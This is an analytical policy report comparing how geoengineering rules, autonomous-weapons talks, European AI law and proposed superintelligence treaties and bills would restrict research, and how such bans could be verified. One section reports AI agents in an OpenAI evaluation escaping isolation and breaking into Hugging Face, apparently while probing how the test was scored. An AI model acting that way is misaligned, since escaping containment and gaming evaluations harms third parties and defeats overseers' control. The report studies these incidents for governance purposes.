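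The ETC Group, which campaigns against geoengineering, welcomed the decision because it put the United Nations in charge instead of small groups of scientists. Bart Gordon, who chaired the science committee of the US House of Representatives, warned the same day that a moratorium that "stifles science" would be a mistake. He opposed using the technology but thought governments needed to understand their options. His objection is strong if officials read the exemption narrowly, because the ban lasts until the science is adequate, and some of that science requires outdoor tests.

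The decision has left governments considerable freedom because it is not legally binding and the United States is not a party to the convention. In 2021 Harvard scientists cancelled a balloon test in Sweden after the Saami Council, which represents Indigenous people in the region, objected. Britain, which is a party, announced funding in 2025 for research that included small outdoor experiments.

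### Marine experiments in 2026

Scientists are now studying a wider range of ocean techniques. Some add alkaline substances to seawater so that it absorbs more carbon dioxide, and others sink seaweed or crop waste. The *Feeder Report 2026* (2026) from OSPAR, which administers a marine treaty for the north-east Atlantic, counts 147 recorded projects worldwide, 48 of them in the treaty area. Most are still concepts or experiments, and nobody has begun large-scale operations in that area. The restrictions have not halted the field, but they are not the only reason for the lack of deployment, because the techniques are also immature and expensive.

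In October 2026 the parties to the dumping treaties adopted assessment frameworks for ocean fertilisation, alkaline substances and sinking biomass. PortNews' *IMO adopts assessment frameworks for three marine geoengineering methods* (2026) describes steps much like those of 2010, from an initial screening to a review after the project. The parties had also been preparing a framework for making the sea surface or clouds more reflective, but it was not among the three. La Prensa's *OMI establece nuevas reglas para evaluar proyectos de geoingeniería marina* (2026) notes that the new frameworks do not give commercial projects a general licence.

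The parties have found the rule against financial gain hard to apply. In IMO's *Statement on Marine Geoengineering* in 2025, they noted that the number of projects was growing, with some carried out by private companies, and agreed to seek a common interpretation of the rule in the 2013 amendment. Many of these companies hope to sell credits for the carbon they remove. On a strict reading, a company that sold credits from a trial could not call the trial research, even if independent scientists had designed it and the company published everything. A looser reading would let the company pay for each trial by selling the credits, and it could sell more credits by putting more material into the sea.

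## Autonomous weapons and current AI law: rules on use that exempt research

Scientists who want to fertilise a patch of ocean are supposed to convince a government that their work is research before they begin. AI developers rarely have to do anything similar, because the AI rules that governments have adopted or are discussing mostly apply when somebody sells a system, deploys it or uses it as a weapon, and don't cover most earlier work.

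### The blinding-laser protocol as a model

Campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons often cite the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers. It belongs to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons whose effects are excessively cruel or indiscriminate. Article 1 of the protocol forbids states to use or transfer laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, even if blinding is only one of the weapon's combat functions. However, Article 3 excludes blindness that is a side effect of a lawful use of lasers, such as an attack on an enemy's optical equipment.

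The protocol does not forbid states to develop, make or store blinding lasers, and nobody has a right to inspect their stockpiles. Laser research continued, including in the military, and armies have since developed lasers that shoot down drones.

In *Precedent for Preemption* (2015), Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic argued that the protocol was a good model for autonomous weapons because states had used it to ban blinding lasers before they spread, without hampering useful laser technology.

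The comparison holds for research, but the military stakes are different. Armies gave up little by renouncing blinding lasers, because they had many other ways to disable a soldier. A drone that picks its own targets can keep fighting after the enemy has jammed its radio link, which is a large advantage. Violations would also be harder to recognise. A doctor can examine an eye injury, but investigators may not be able to tell from a drone's wreckage whether a person or a program chose the target.

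### What the experts agreed in September 2026

The CCW's 128 parties have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. From 2024 to 2026, their Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) met formally for 30 days, working from a draft by its Dutch chairman, Robert in den Bosch.

An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), would have restricted some work before a weapon was used. It would have barred states from making, acquiring, storing or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. States could have kept the minimum number needed for training and developing countermeasures, but would have had to destroy those weapons afterwards.

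In den Bosch removed the paragraph on 3 September 2026, the day before the talks were due to end. According to an unofficial automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he did so because some delegations rejected "shall" as implying a treaty, while he feared that "should" would weaken states' existing duties. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion, and Austria pointed out that the paragraph had covered manufacturing.

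The group adopted its non-binding report by consensus that weekend. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* quotes the campaign group Stop Killer Robots saying that governments had "substantially diluted" the text in the last hours.

The agreed text does not appear to restrict research. In den Bosch's summary a week later, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, listed a definition of the weapons, the application of the law of war, human judgement and control, measures to reduce risk over a weapon's life, and accountability. Some of this affects development. The December draft, for example, asked states to review a weapon's lawfulness while they were still studying or developing it, and legal reviews remained in the text on the last day. But a review only requires officials to ask whether an army could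 lawfully use the weapon, so engineers can still build a prototype to find out what it does.

The broad definition has little effect on researchers while the rules concern only use, but it could matter more if states later agreed to restrict development. According to the United Nations transcript of 4 September, in den Bosch said that the definition depends on what a system "is capable of", and that the group had not adopted proposals based on a system's purpose or primary function. The blinding-laser protocol depends instead on what a laser is designed to do, so it clearly does not cover a surgeon's laser. A ban on developing anything capable of selecting and attacking targets by itself could cover a laboratory prototype that nobody intended to use in war.

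Türkiye and India tried to keep research exempt. Türkiye put on record that nothing in the report should affect "legitimate research, development and industrial activities" or require anyone to share source code or training data. India told the preparatory meeting for the Review Conference that a future framework should not impede legitimate research.

In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposed a stricter rule that would ban both developing and using autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC doubted that such weapons could reliably spare civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers, and feared that police forces and criminals would acquire them. The ban would restrict weapons development, but engineers could still study how a camera recognises a pedestrian.

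### The Review Conference in November

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Amnesty International, Stop Killer Robots and Human Rights Watch had asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol banning some autonomous weapons and regulating others (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026). Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiations on a binding instrument.

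Around 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press, which cites Reuters. The CCW works by consensus, so even one objection could have blocked the proposal.

Early on Saturday 21 November, the parties agreed on a compromise. The expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 working on an instrument and recommend in 2028 whether it should be legally binding, A News reports. The conference president, Julien Thöni, said some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", so the parties settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

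Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate one immediately. According to A News, it pointed out that 163 states had supported such negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee in October.

In September, Russia had told the preparatory meeting that existing law already applies to these weapons, that it saw no convincing case for further restrictions, and that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war. The United States wanted more time for legal and technical work, with voluntary exchanges about national practice. China asked for a mandate that everyone could accept.

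Russia is right that attacking civilians is illegal whatever the weapon. But the law of war mainly governs how armies use weapons, so it offers little to a government worried about what its neighbour is building. Austria replied that without common rules, each country would interpret the law in its own way. Supporters of a treaty could move negotiations to the UN General Assembly, where no single country can block them, but a treaty adopted there would not bind the military powers that stayed out.

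### Research exemptions in European AI law

Civilian AI law also leaves most research unrestricted. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, applies in all 27 member states and to foreign companies that offer AI there. Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development, so a purely scientific tool can remain exempt while scientists use it. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on any AI system or model before it reaches the market or enters service, so a commercial product loses this exemption on release.

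The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions. A company that wants to test hiring software on real applicants, for example, needs a regulator's approval and normally the applicants' consent. The test can last up to six months and can be extended once by the same length. Other European laws, such as those on data protection, still apply in the laboratory.

The act's treatment of the largest models is less clear. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, a threshold that the largest training runs passed by a wide margin in 2025. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. Article 55 also requires developers of these models to assess and reduce serious risks, including those that come from development. In its July 2025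 guidelines, the Commission counted a model's life from the start of its main pre-training run.

But the act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before release. These provisions are hard to reconcile. The most workable reading is that a developer who plans to offer a model in Europe has some duties during training, while one who never plans to release it has none.

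The Council of Europe, a 46-country organisation separate from the European Union, opened a convention on AI and human rights for signature in September 2024. Article 3 exempts research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing or similar work could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The European Union's exception depends instead on where and how a test takes place.

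The convention applies fully to public authorities and companies acting for them. Governments must also address risks from other private companies, but have considerable freedom in deciding how. The table compares the two sets of rules, assuming the convention is in force and the work takes place in Europe.

| Model or system still in the laboratory | EU AI Act | Council of Europe convention |
|---|---|---|
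| A university trains a model solely to study how it learns | Exempt | Exempt, unless tests could interfere with rights |
| A company trains a model above 10^25 FLOP that it plans to sell in Europe | Some duties probably begin during training | Exempt until available for use, unless tests could interfere with rights |
| A company tests unreleased hiring software on real applicants | Covered as real-world testing | Probably covered, because the test could affect applicants' rights |
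| A company uses an unreleased model for its own AI research | Probably exempt | Unclear, because its staff already use the model |

In-house use is the hardest case. A company could keep its most capable model unreleased for a year and use it to write software and design the next model. An introductory note to the EU act suggests that the duties on general-purpose models do not apply when a model is used only for internal work that is not essential to providing others with a product or service and does not affect people's rights. A company could argue that designing a successor qualifies. Regulators could reply that the work is essential to the company's future products, but the act doesn't settle the point.

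Neither law would fill the gap left by the autonomous-weapons talks. The EU act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the Council of Europe convention excludes national defence.

Both laws also have limited force so far. The EU's rules on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and under the act, the Commission could fine the models' developers from August 2026. But lawmakers postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The European Union, the United States and Britain were among the first to sign the Council of Europe convention, but it needs five ratifications to take effect, including at least three from Council members, and was not in force at the end of 2025.

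### The break-in at Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents caused harm during a test by breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Agents are AI models that use software tools to carry out tasks largely by themselves. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well its agents could attack computer systems and had meant to keep them isolated.

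Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. METR thought the agents had mainly been trying to find out how the evaluation was scored.

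The European exemptions are poorly suited to this case. If the evaluation had taken place in Europe, OpenAI could have argued that it was laboratory testing and therefore exempt under Article 2(8). The act defines real-world testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, and OpenAI had not intended to test anything on Hugging Face. A regulator could answer that the evaluation stopped being a laboratory test once the agents reached another company's computers, but the harm had begun by then.

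The Council of Europe's wording suits such accidents better because it can cover a test before anything goes wrong. A government could decide that testing hundreds of agents trained to attack computers has the potential to interfere with privacy, for example if the agents might escape and reach personal data. But the government would have to know about the test in advance, and the convention does not require developers to report every test.

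Under ordinary law, victims of a break-in can still sue and prosecutors can bring charges, but many computer crimes require intent, which is hard to prove when a company did not want the attack to happen. These laws also mostly take effect after the damage. The incident was more like a leak from a virus laboratory than the misuse of a product, so a rule that applies only after release could not have prevented it.

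### What binds countries in late 2026

No treaty in force limits the capability of the AI models a country may build, although some researchers have drafted treaties that would. The EU AI Act is binding, but it regulates the EU market and does not restrict what other countries do at home.

The United States and China have mainly agreed to hold talks on AI. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. This political statement covered one use of AI and did not restrict research.

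After President Donald Trump met Xi in September 2026, the American government announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement used the plainer name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). Neither government announced a limit on AI development. The channel could be useful if AI agents escaped in one country and attacked computers in the other, because officials could explain that the attack was an accident before anyone retaliated.

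On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. AP reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. These measures could apply to a model before its release, when European law is weakest. But NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. It places no obligation on other countries, including China.

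## Draft agreements against superintelligence: which AI research they would ban

In October 2025 tens of thousands of people, including AI researchers and public figures, signed a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The statement did not specify which research would have to stop, but a month later Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty that does.

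The United States and China would lead the coalition of member states, and either could veto its decisions. A technical body would write the detailed rules and coordinate inspections. Scher and colleagues accept that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt the draft.

The introduction uses the usual definition of superintelligence, but Article II of the draft treaty covers any AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a model for that ability, so Article II presumes that anyone who exceeds the treaty's limits without permission is trying to create superintelligence. An AI company that carried out an oversized training run without permission could not defend it by showing a peaceful purpose, although a laboratory can use that defense under the Biological Weapons Convention.

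### Limits on training runs and chips

| Activity | Rule in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Training a model with less than 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Training a model with 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Report in advance; inspectors must approve the run |
| Training a model with more than 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Training an existing model further, with more than 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |
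| Grouping chips with more computing power than 16 H100s | Only in a declared and monitored facility |

The technical body could change these numbers. It could also authorise exceptions for work such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, even above 10^24 FLOP.

Without the limit on further training, a developer could take an existing model and keep improving it. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone can download many of them.

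Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would become a heavy burden for universities. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train. A team that wanted to train a similar model to study it would have to submit all its code and data, then wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. It could use only methods on an approved list, so it could study how a known method behaves at that size but could not try a new one until the technical body had added it to the list.

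The limit on chips is meant to make the limits on training enforceable. Sixteen H100s, which are AI chips made by Nvidia, cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Scher and colleagues chose 16 partly by calculating how long that many chips would take to reach each training limit.

One H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, and about twice as many with less precise 8-bit numbers. The calculation assumes 8-bit numbers and chips that reach half their theoretical speed, so 16 chips perform about 1.58 × 10^16 operations per second. At that rate, the owner of 16 undeclared chips could reach 10^22 operations, where monitoring begins, in about 7.3 days. Reaching 10^24, where the outright ban begins, would take a hundred times as long, or about two years.

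Scher and colleagues compare their cap of 10^24 FLOP with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The comparison is imperfect because the same amount of compute will train a better model each year for as long as researchers keep improving the methods, whereas a 150-kiloton explosion is as powerful now as it was in 1974. If the compute needed for a given capability kept falling threefold a year, 16 chips could match the result of today's two-year run in about eight months with methods one year newer, and in nine days with methods four years newer.

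### Why the draft also restricts research

The main reason for adding research restrictions to the limits on compute is that, if methods kept improving, inspectors would have to look for ever smaller groups of chips and eventually for home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try.

They also worry that a sudden discovery could weaken the treaty before anyone had time to lower the limits. They argue that much better methods must exist because people learn from far less data than current AI models need. This is a fair argument that improvement is possible, but it is little help in predicting how soon researchers will find those methods. Finally, they worry that researchers might develop a kind of AI that does not use deep learning and needs few specialised chips.

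The threefold estimate probably overstates how quickly methods would improve under the treaty, because it comes from a period when companies had more compute each year to test their ideas. Researchers limited to small experiments would probably make slower progress, since a method that works in a small model may fail in a large one. A ban on large training runs would therefore slow research into methods even without Article VIII. But researchers could still develop ideas and test them on small models, so there is still a case for some restriction on research.

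### What Article VIII would forbid

Article VIII restricts research only if it would materially advance AI towards superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify. It lists four categories:

- better training methods for general-purpose AI, if they would significantly increase capabilities towards superintelligence or "dramatically reduce" the compute needed;
- methods for training AI across many separate places, if they would let someone develop superintelligence outside monitored facilities, and methods designed to evade the compute limits;
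- advances in manufacturing chips relevant to AI;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

A division of the technical body would classify the restricted work as either controlled or prohibited. Scientists could continue controlled research, but their governments would have to monitor it and let the division review it. The draft does not specify which of the four categories would be prohibited, so the division would decide how strict the treaty was in practice.

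States also could not assist or share prohibited research, which includes funding, supervising, teaching or publishing it. A lecturer could probably still explain how today's models work, since the restriction applies to improvements. But a professor could not supervise a doctoral student looking for a prohibited improvement, and a journal could not publish the result.

Research on specific applications is "permitted and encouraged" if it does not advance general cognitive abilities. The examples include medical diagnosis, drug discovery, materials science, climate modelling and robots for particular tasks.

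The research restrictions drafted by Scher and colleagues may do more damage outside AI than the negligible amount they hope for. They write in their own commentary that factories use some of the same processes to make AI chips and smartphone chips. Restricting research on better ways to manufacture AI chips could therefore hold back ordinary electronics. They estimate that the main AI hardware companies employ around a million people, though only a small share do the critical research.

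### Four projects under two versions

A broader, earlier version of the treaty is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the same institute. Its *Article VIII* restricts any improvement to the methods used to create frontier models that would make AI more capable or efficient. *Article II* defines those methods to include model designs, the preparation of training data and post-training, but not the writing of better instructions for a finished model. Article VIII also restricts all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning, and training methods designed for consumer hardware. It contains no clause permitting research on applications.

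The four projects below are invented, and their classifications are an interpretation of the two texts. An optimiser is the algorithm that adjusts a model's weights during training.

| Invented project | November 2025 draft | Earlier version |
|---|---|---|
| A hospital uses known methods to train a small model that finds tumours in scans | Permitted and encouraged | Not restricted, but no clause protects it |
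| A university invents an optimiser that trains general-purpose models with 5 per cent less compute | Unclear | Restricted |
| A laboratory studies why an existing model lies, then tries a new training method to make it more honest | Study unrestricted; training method unclear | Study unrestricted; training method probably restricted |
| A student invents a way to train small models on one gaming computer | Probably unrestricted | Restricted |

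The optimiser's 5 per cent saving is not dramatic, so the text of the November draft seems to allow it. But about 21 such savings, applied one after another, would cut the compute needed by a factor of three, which is a year's progress at the estimated rate. The commentary on Article VIII says the prohibition would need to cover "all research that might make AIs more efficient to train", which is much closer to the earlier version than to the text it explains. The treaty would stop most academic research on training methods if the division followed the commentary, but would let progress continue in small steps if it followed the text.

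Article VIII has no express exception for safety research, so it could prohibit work that would help end the halt. One condition Scher and colleagues suggest for ending the halt is a strong record of research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Simply examining a model should be lawful under both versions. But a training method that makes a model more reliable usually also makes it more useful, and an official might call that an increase in capability. The negotiators could fix this by listing safety research as controlled rather than prohibited.

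If the student's method instead linked thousands of gaming computers over the internet, the earlier version would restrict it, and the November draft probably would too, because someone could use it to train a large model outside monitored facilities.

### The British bill

Alex Sobel, a Labour member of Parliament, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in September 2026. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) reports that ControlAI, a non-profit, drafted the bill. It defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage British security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities.

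ControlAI's earlier draft, also titled *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, has almost the same definition and lists those authorities as the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. The draft shows how the ban was meant to work, although other clauses may have changed before Sobel introduced the bill.

The earlier draft requires ministers to monitor who uses large amounts of compute, but sets no limit in FLOP. It also restricts four abilities that it treats as signs of approaching superintelligence: breaking into computer systems, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technologies such as weapons. Each counts only if the AI can do it without meaningful human direction.

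A person would commit an offence by intentionally developing superintelligence or helping to develop it. Work designed to materially improve any of the four abilities would count as helping. The accused could not plead that the work was "an adjunct to research for other purposes" or that it was meant to produce benefits. A person could be imprisoned for life, and a company could be fined £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

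A security company might train an AI agent to break into computer networks by itself so that clients can find and repair their weaknesses. Despite this protective purpose, the company would probably commit an offence, because the training is designed to improve one of the four abilities. A British AI laboratory could not use a protective purpose as a defence, although an American defence laboratory could call its work on a biological bomblet protective.

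Research is ruled out as a defence only for the intentional offence. A separate reckless offence covers people who disregard a substantial risk that their work could help to create superintelligence. A court would presume that this risk existed if the work had materially improved one of the four abilities, and would then ask whether a reasonable person with the same knowledge would have gone ahead. General-purpose models often get better at breaking into computers as they get better at programming, so the presumption could apply to a large share of frontier development.

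Another clause would ban attempts to automate AI research. A scientist could still ask an AI system to write code for an experiment she had designed, but she could not set up a system to choose and run its own experiments overnight unless a person had approved each important stage in advance. This rule is fairly clear and restricts a research method rather than a subject. However, it could also restrict safety researchers who want AI systems to test many ideas.

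The earlier draft would also oblige the British government to seek a worldwide agreement banning superintelligence. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 members of both houses of Parliament asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill, and that the government said it was not the right approach. Parliament scheduled the second reading for 13 November 2026. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* considered the bill unlikely to progress much further, since few bills of this kind become law without government backing.

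### The Sanders-Casar bill

In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a similar bill on 23 September 2026. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Developers would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems. Some violations would carry up to 20 years in prison, which Global News' *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* (2026) compares to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

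The official descriptions of the bill define superintelligence differently. A summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, AI that someone could easily modify to do so, and AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office refers to systems that "surpass human intelligence". The difference matters to researchers because a ban on AI that matches humans would restrict their work much earlier than a ban on AI that surpasses them.

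According to Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, the temporary pause would apply to systems trained with more than 10^25 operations. That is ten times the limit in Scher's draft, so far more academic work would remain unrestricted. But if the pause depended on compute alone, better methods would gradually weaken it too.

The bill had little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress of 2026. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and Landes reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari then called for the same measures. The existing bills lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them first, so their supporters would probably have to reintroduce them. They would also face President Trump, who has resisted broad federal oversight of AI.

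### Are the boundaries too vague?

Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) objects that AI already in use has the traits the American bill would ban. The objection is strong against the bill's wording "match or exceed", because a prosecutor could point to many tasks on which existing models perform as well as people, and nobody has said how many tasks make a "broad range". Sanders and Casar could answer the objection by removing "match" or by defining the range of tasks.

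Definitions based on effects avoid that problem, but developers can't know in advance whether a planned model will be able to defeat an army, and building it to find out would be dangerous. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but use FLOP because nobody can confidently predict a new model's capabilities. Developers can estimate the FLOP before training starts.

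No such measurement exists for the research rules, and much of their detail is unsettled. Scher and colleagues call their numbers guesses and admit that their definition of AI is "possibly too broad", since it should not cover spellcheckers. They defend some of this breadth by arguing that a treaty naming only today's methods would give researchers a reason to invent an AI that fell outside it. They leave several other definitions to unwritten annexes.

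Their draft would let researchers ask the technical body whether a project was allowed. That would help a scientist with a borderline idea, much as the American review board is supposed to help virologists. But in an emergency, the head of the technical body could also change the boundaries of restricted research immediately, for up to thirty days, without the council's approval. An experiment that was lawful when a team started it could be prohibited the next day. The draft would be fairer if it protected researchers who had relied on an earlier ruling.

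### Free expression and the *Progressive* case

Bans on teaching and publishing raise constitutional problems in the United States, because a treaty cannot override the First Amendment's protection of speech. Scher and colleagues point to the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made certain information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, even a private citizen with no access to government files. Lawyers call such information "born secret".

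The government tried to enforce this rule in 1979 against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to publish an article by the journalist Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had worked out the design from unclassified sources and interviews. A federal judge blocked publication, but while the magazine was appealing, a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter containing similar information. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published the article that November. The Supreme Court never ruled on whether the born-secret rule was constitutional.

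The case gives some support to a publication ban, because a judge blocked an article about a weapon that could kill millions. But the order failed after about six months. Secrecy would be harder to maintain in AI, where far more people have the skills to rediscover an idea. The government would also find it harder to show immediate danger from a paper on optimisers than from a description of a hydrogen bomb.

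American officials had similar trouble with encryption in the 1990s, when export rules required a licence to publish certain computer code. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued, and in 1999 a federal appeals panel agreed that the rules violated his freedom of speech. The court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed the rules. Courts would probably accept a ban on running a dangerous experiment more readily than a ban on writing about one. Governments could therefore begin by restricting funding and experiments, and restrict publication only for the narrowest possible set of discoveries.

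The proposed penalties add to the concern. Scher and colleagues suggest that states might consider treating deliberate attempts to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. They acknowledge that a government could abuse powers to track researchers, but argue that superintelligence would be more dangerous to freedom because it might give a handful of people control of the most powerful technology in the world. That argument depends on the prediction that superintelligence would otherwise arrive soon. Someone who thinks it is fifty years away would be accepting surveillance now for a distant benefit.

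### The benefits that a ban would give up

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would mean giving up beneficial AI capabilities, but say that people could keep using existing models and that specialised research would continue. Companies could still run today's chatbots, for instance, and a hospital could still build a better tumour detector.

This reply is weak because useful applications often depend on general advances, which sometimes come from work on applications. Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017 and tested it mainly on machine translation. Other scientists later used it to predict the shapes of proteins, and companies used it to build chatbots. If Article VIII had been in force in 2017, an official might have approved the translation project and then had to stop anyone from publishing its result. An effective ban would have prevented both the chatbots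 and some of the protein research.

People who think superintelligence would probably kill everyone will accept the loss of medicine and science, which matters much more to those who consider the danger remote. They disagree mostly about the size of the risk, so counting beneficial projects can't settle the question.

### Slowing down instead

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a less restrictive approach in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026. He called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026), Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same.

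None of these steps requires an official to classify research as lawful or unlawful. Companies could slow their largest training runs while universities continued to study and publish new methods. The companies could also slow down without a treaty, and speed up again if the dangers turned out to be smaller than they had feared.

AI companies, however, have an uneven record of slowing down voluntarily. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders lists promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause if their models became too dangerous, and says none has taken meaningful steps to keep its word. That is too harsh on OpenAI, which paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). But in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety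 restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

Competition makes such promises hard to keep. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They also think slowing down relies too much on judgement, because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. Once somebody has trained a dangerous model, governments have to control how people use it as well as how they train the next one.

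Amodei's approach works best if danger appears gradually and evaluators can recognise it in time. If a dangerous ability could appear suddenly in a single training run, a slower pace would delay the disaster but might not give anyone a warning. Scher and colleagues accept that even a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but they doubt it would be long enough to solve alignment, so they want a halt that could last for decades.

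## Whether a ban on AI research could be verified

Governments could probably verify a limit on large training runs if they gave each other's inspectors enough access. A ban on research would be much harder to verify, because some of the most useful experiments need only a few people and a few chips. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on the draft treaty he helped write, Scher (2025) called this difficulty one of the treaty's weak points. He described the proposed checks as a "kitchen sink approach", meaning that inspectors would try many methods and hope the combination worked.

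*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 mechanisms that governments could use to verify restrictions, but leaves open which research they should ban. That limits what the paper can establish, because what inspectors have to look for depends on what is banned. If a treaty banned all new training, inspectors would only have to tell training apart from the ordinary use of finished models, but if it banned improvements that bring superintelligence closer, they would have to understand each experiment and judge where it might lead.

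### Why large training runs are easier to find

One H100 chip draws about as much electricity as an average home, so a data centre with 50,000 of them uses as much as a town. Scher and colleagues expect data centres with 10,000 chips or more to be fairly easy to find. They are unsure about those with 1,000, and think finding groups of fewer than 100 chips could become quite difficult. New chips are easier to track because so few companies can make them. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest patterns on them.

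Once inspectors have found the chips, they can check how the owner uses them. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange large amounts of data, while chips that run a finished model exchange much less. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests giving a group of, say, 128 chips fast connections to one another but only a slow connection to the outside. The group could still answer users' questions, but it could not contribute efficiently to a large training run. Engineers could probably do this with minor changes to existing equipment, although the limit would need revising if developers learned to train models with less communication.

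A small experiment leaves few of these traces. Eight H100s fit in one server and use about as much electricity as eight homes.

### How much compute a new method needs

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined 36 improvements to pre-training used in Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he added up the compute used to train every model in the original paper's experiments and estimated the capacity of the team's chips. About half of the innovations would have been possible with no more than eight H100s, half the number that the draft treaty would let anyone keep undeclared.

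Developing the transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, on one machine with eight older and much slower chips. That is 1/250 of the level at which the draft treaty would start to monitor training. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no computation. Several of these were more efficient ways of doing the same calculation, so researchers could test them without training a whole model. Some of the nine still needed many chips for a short time.

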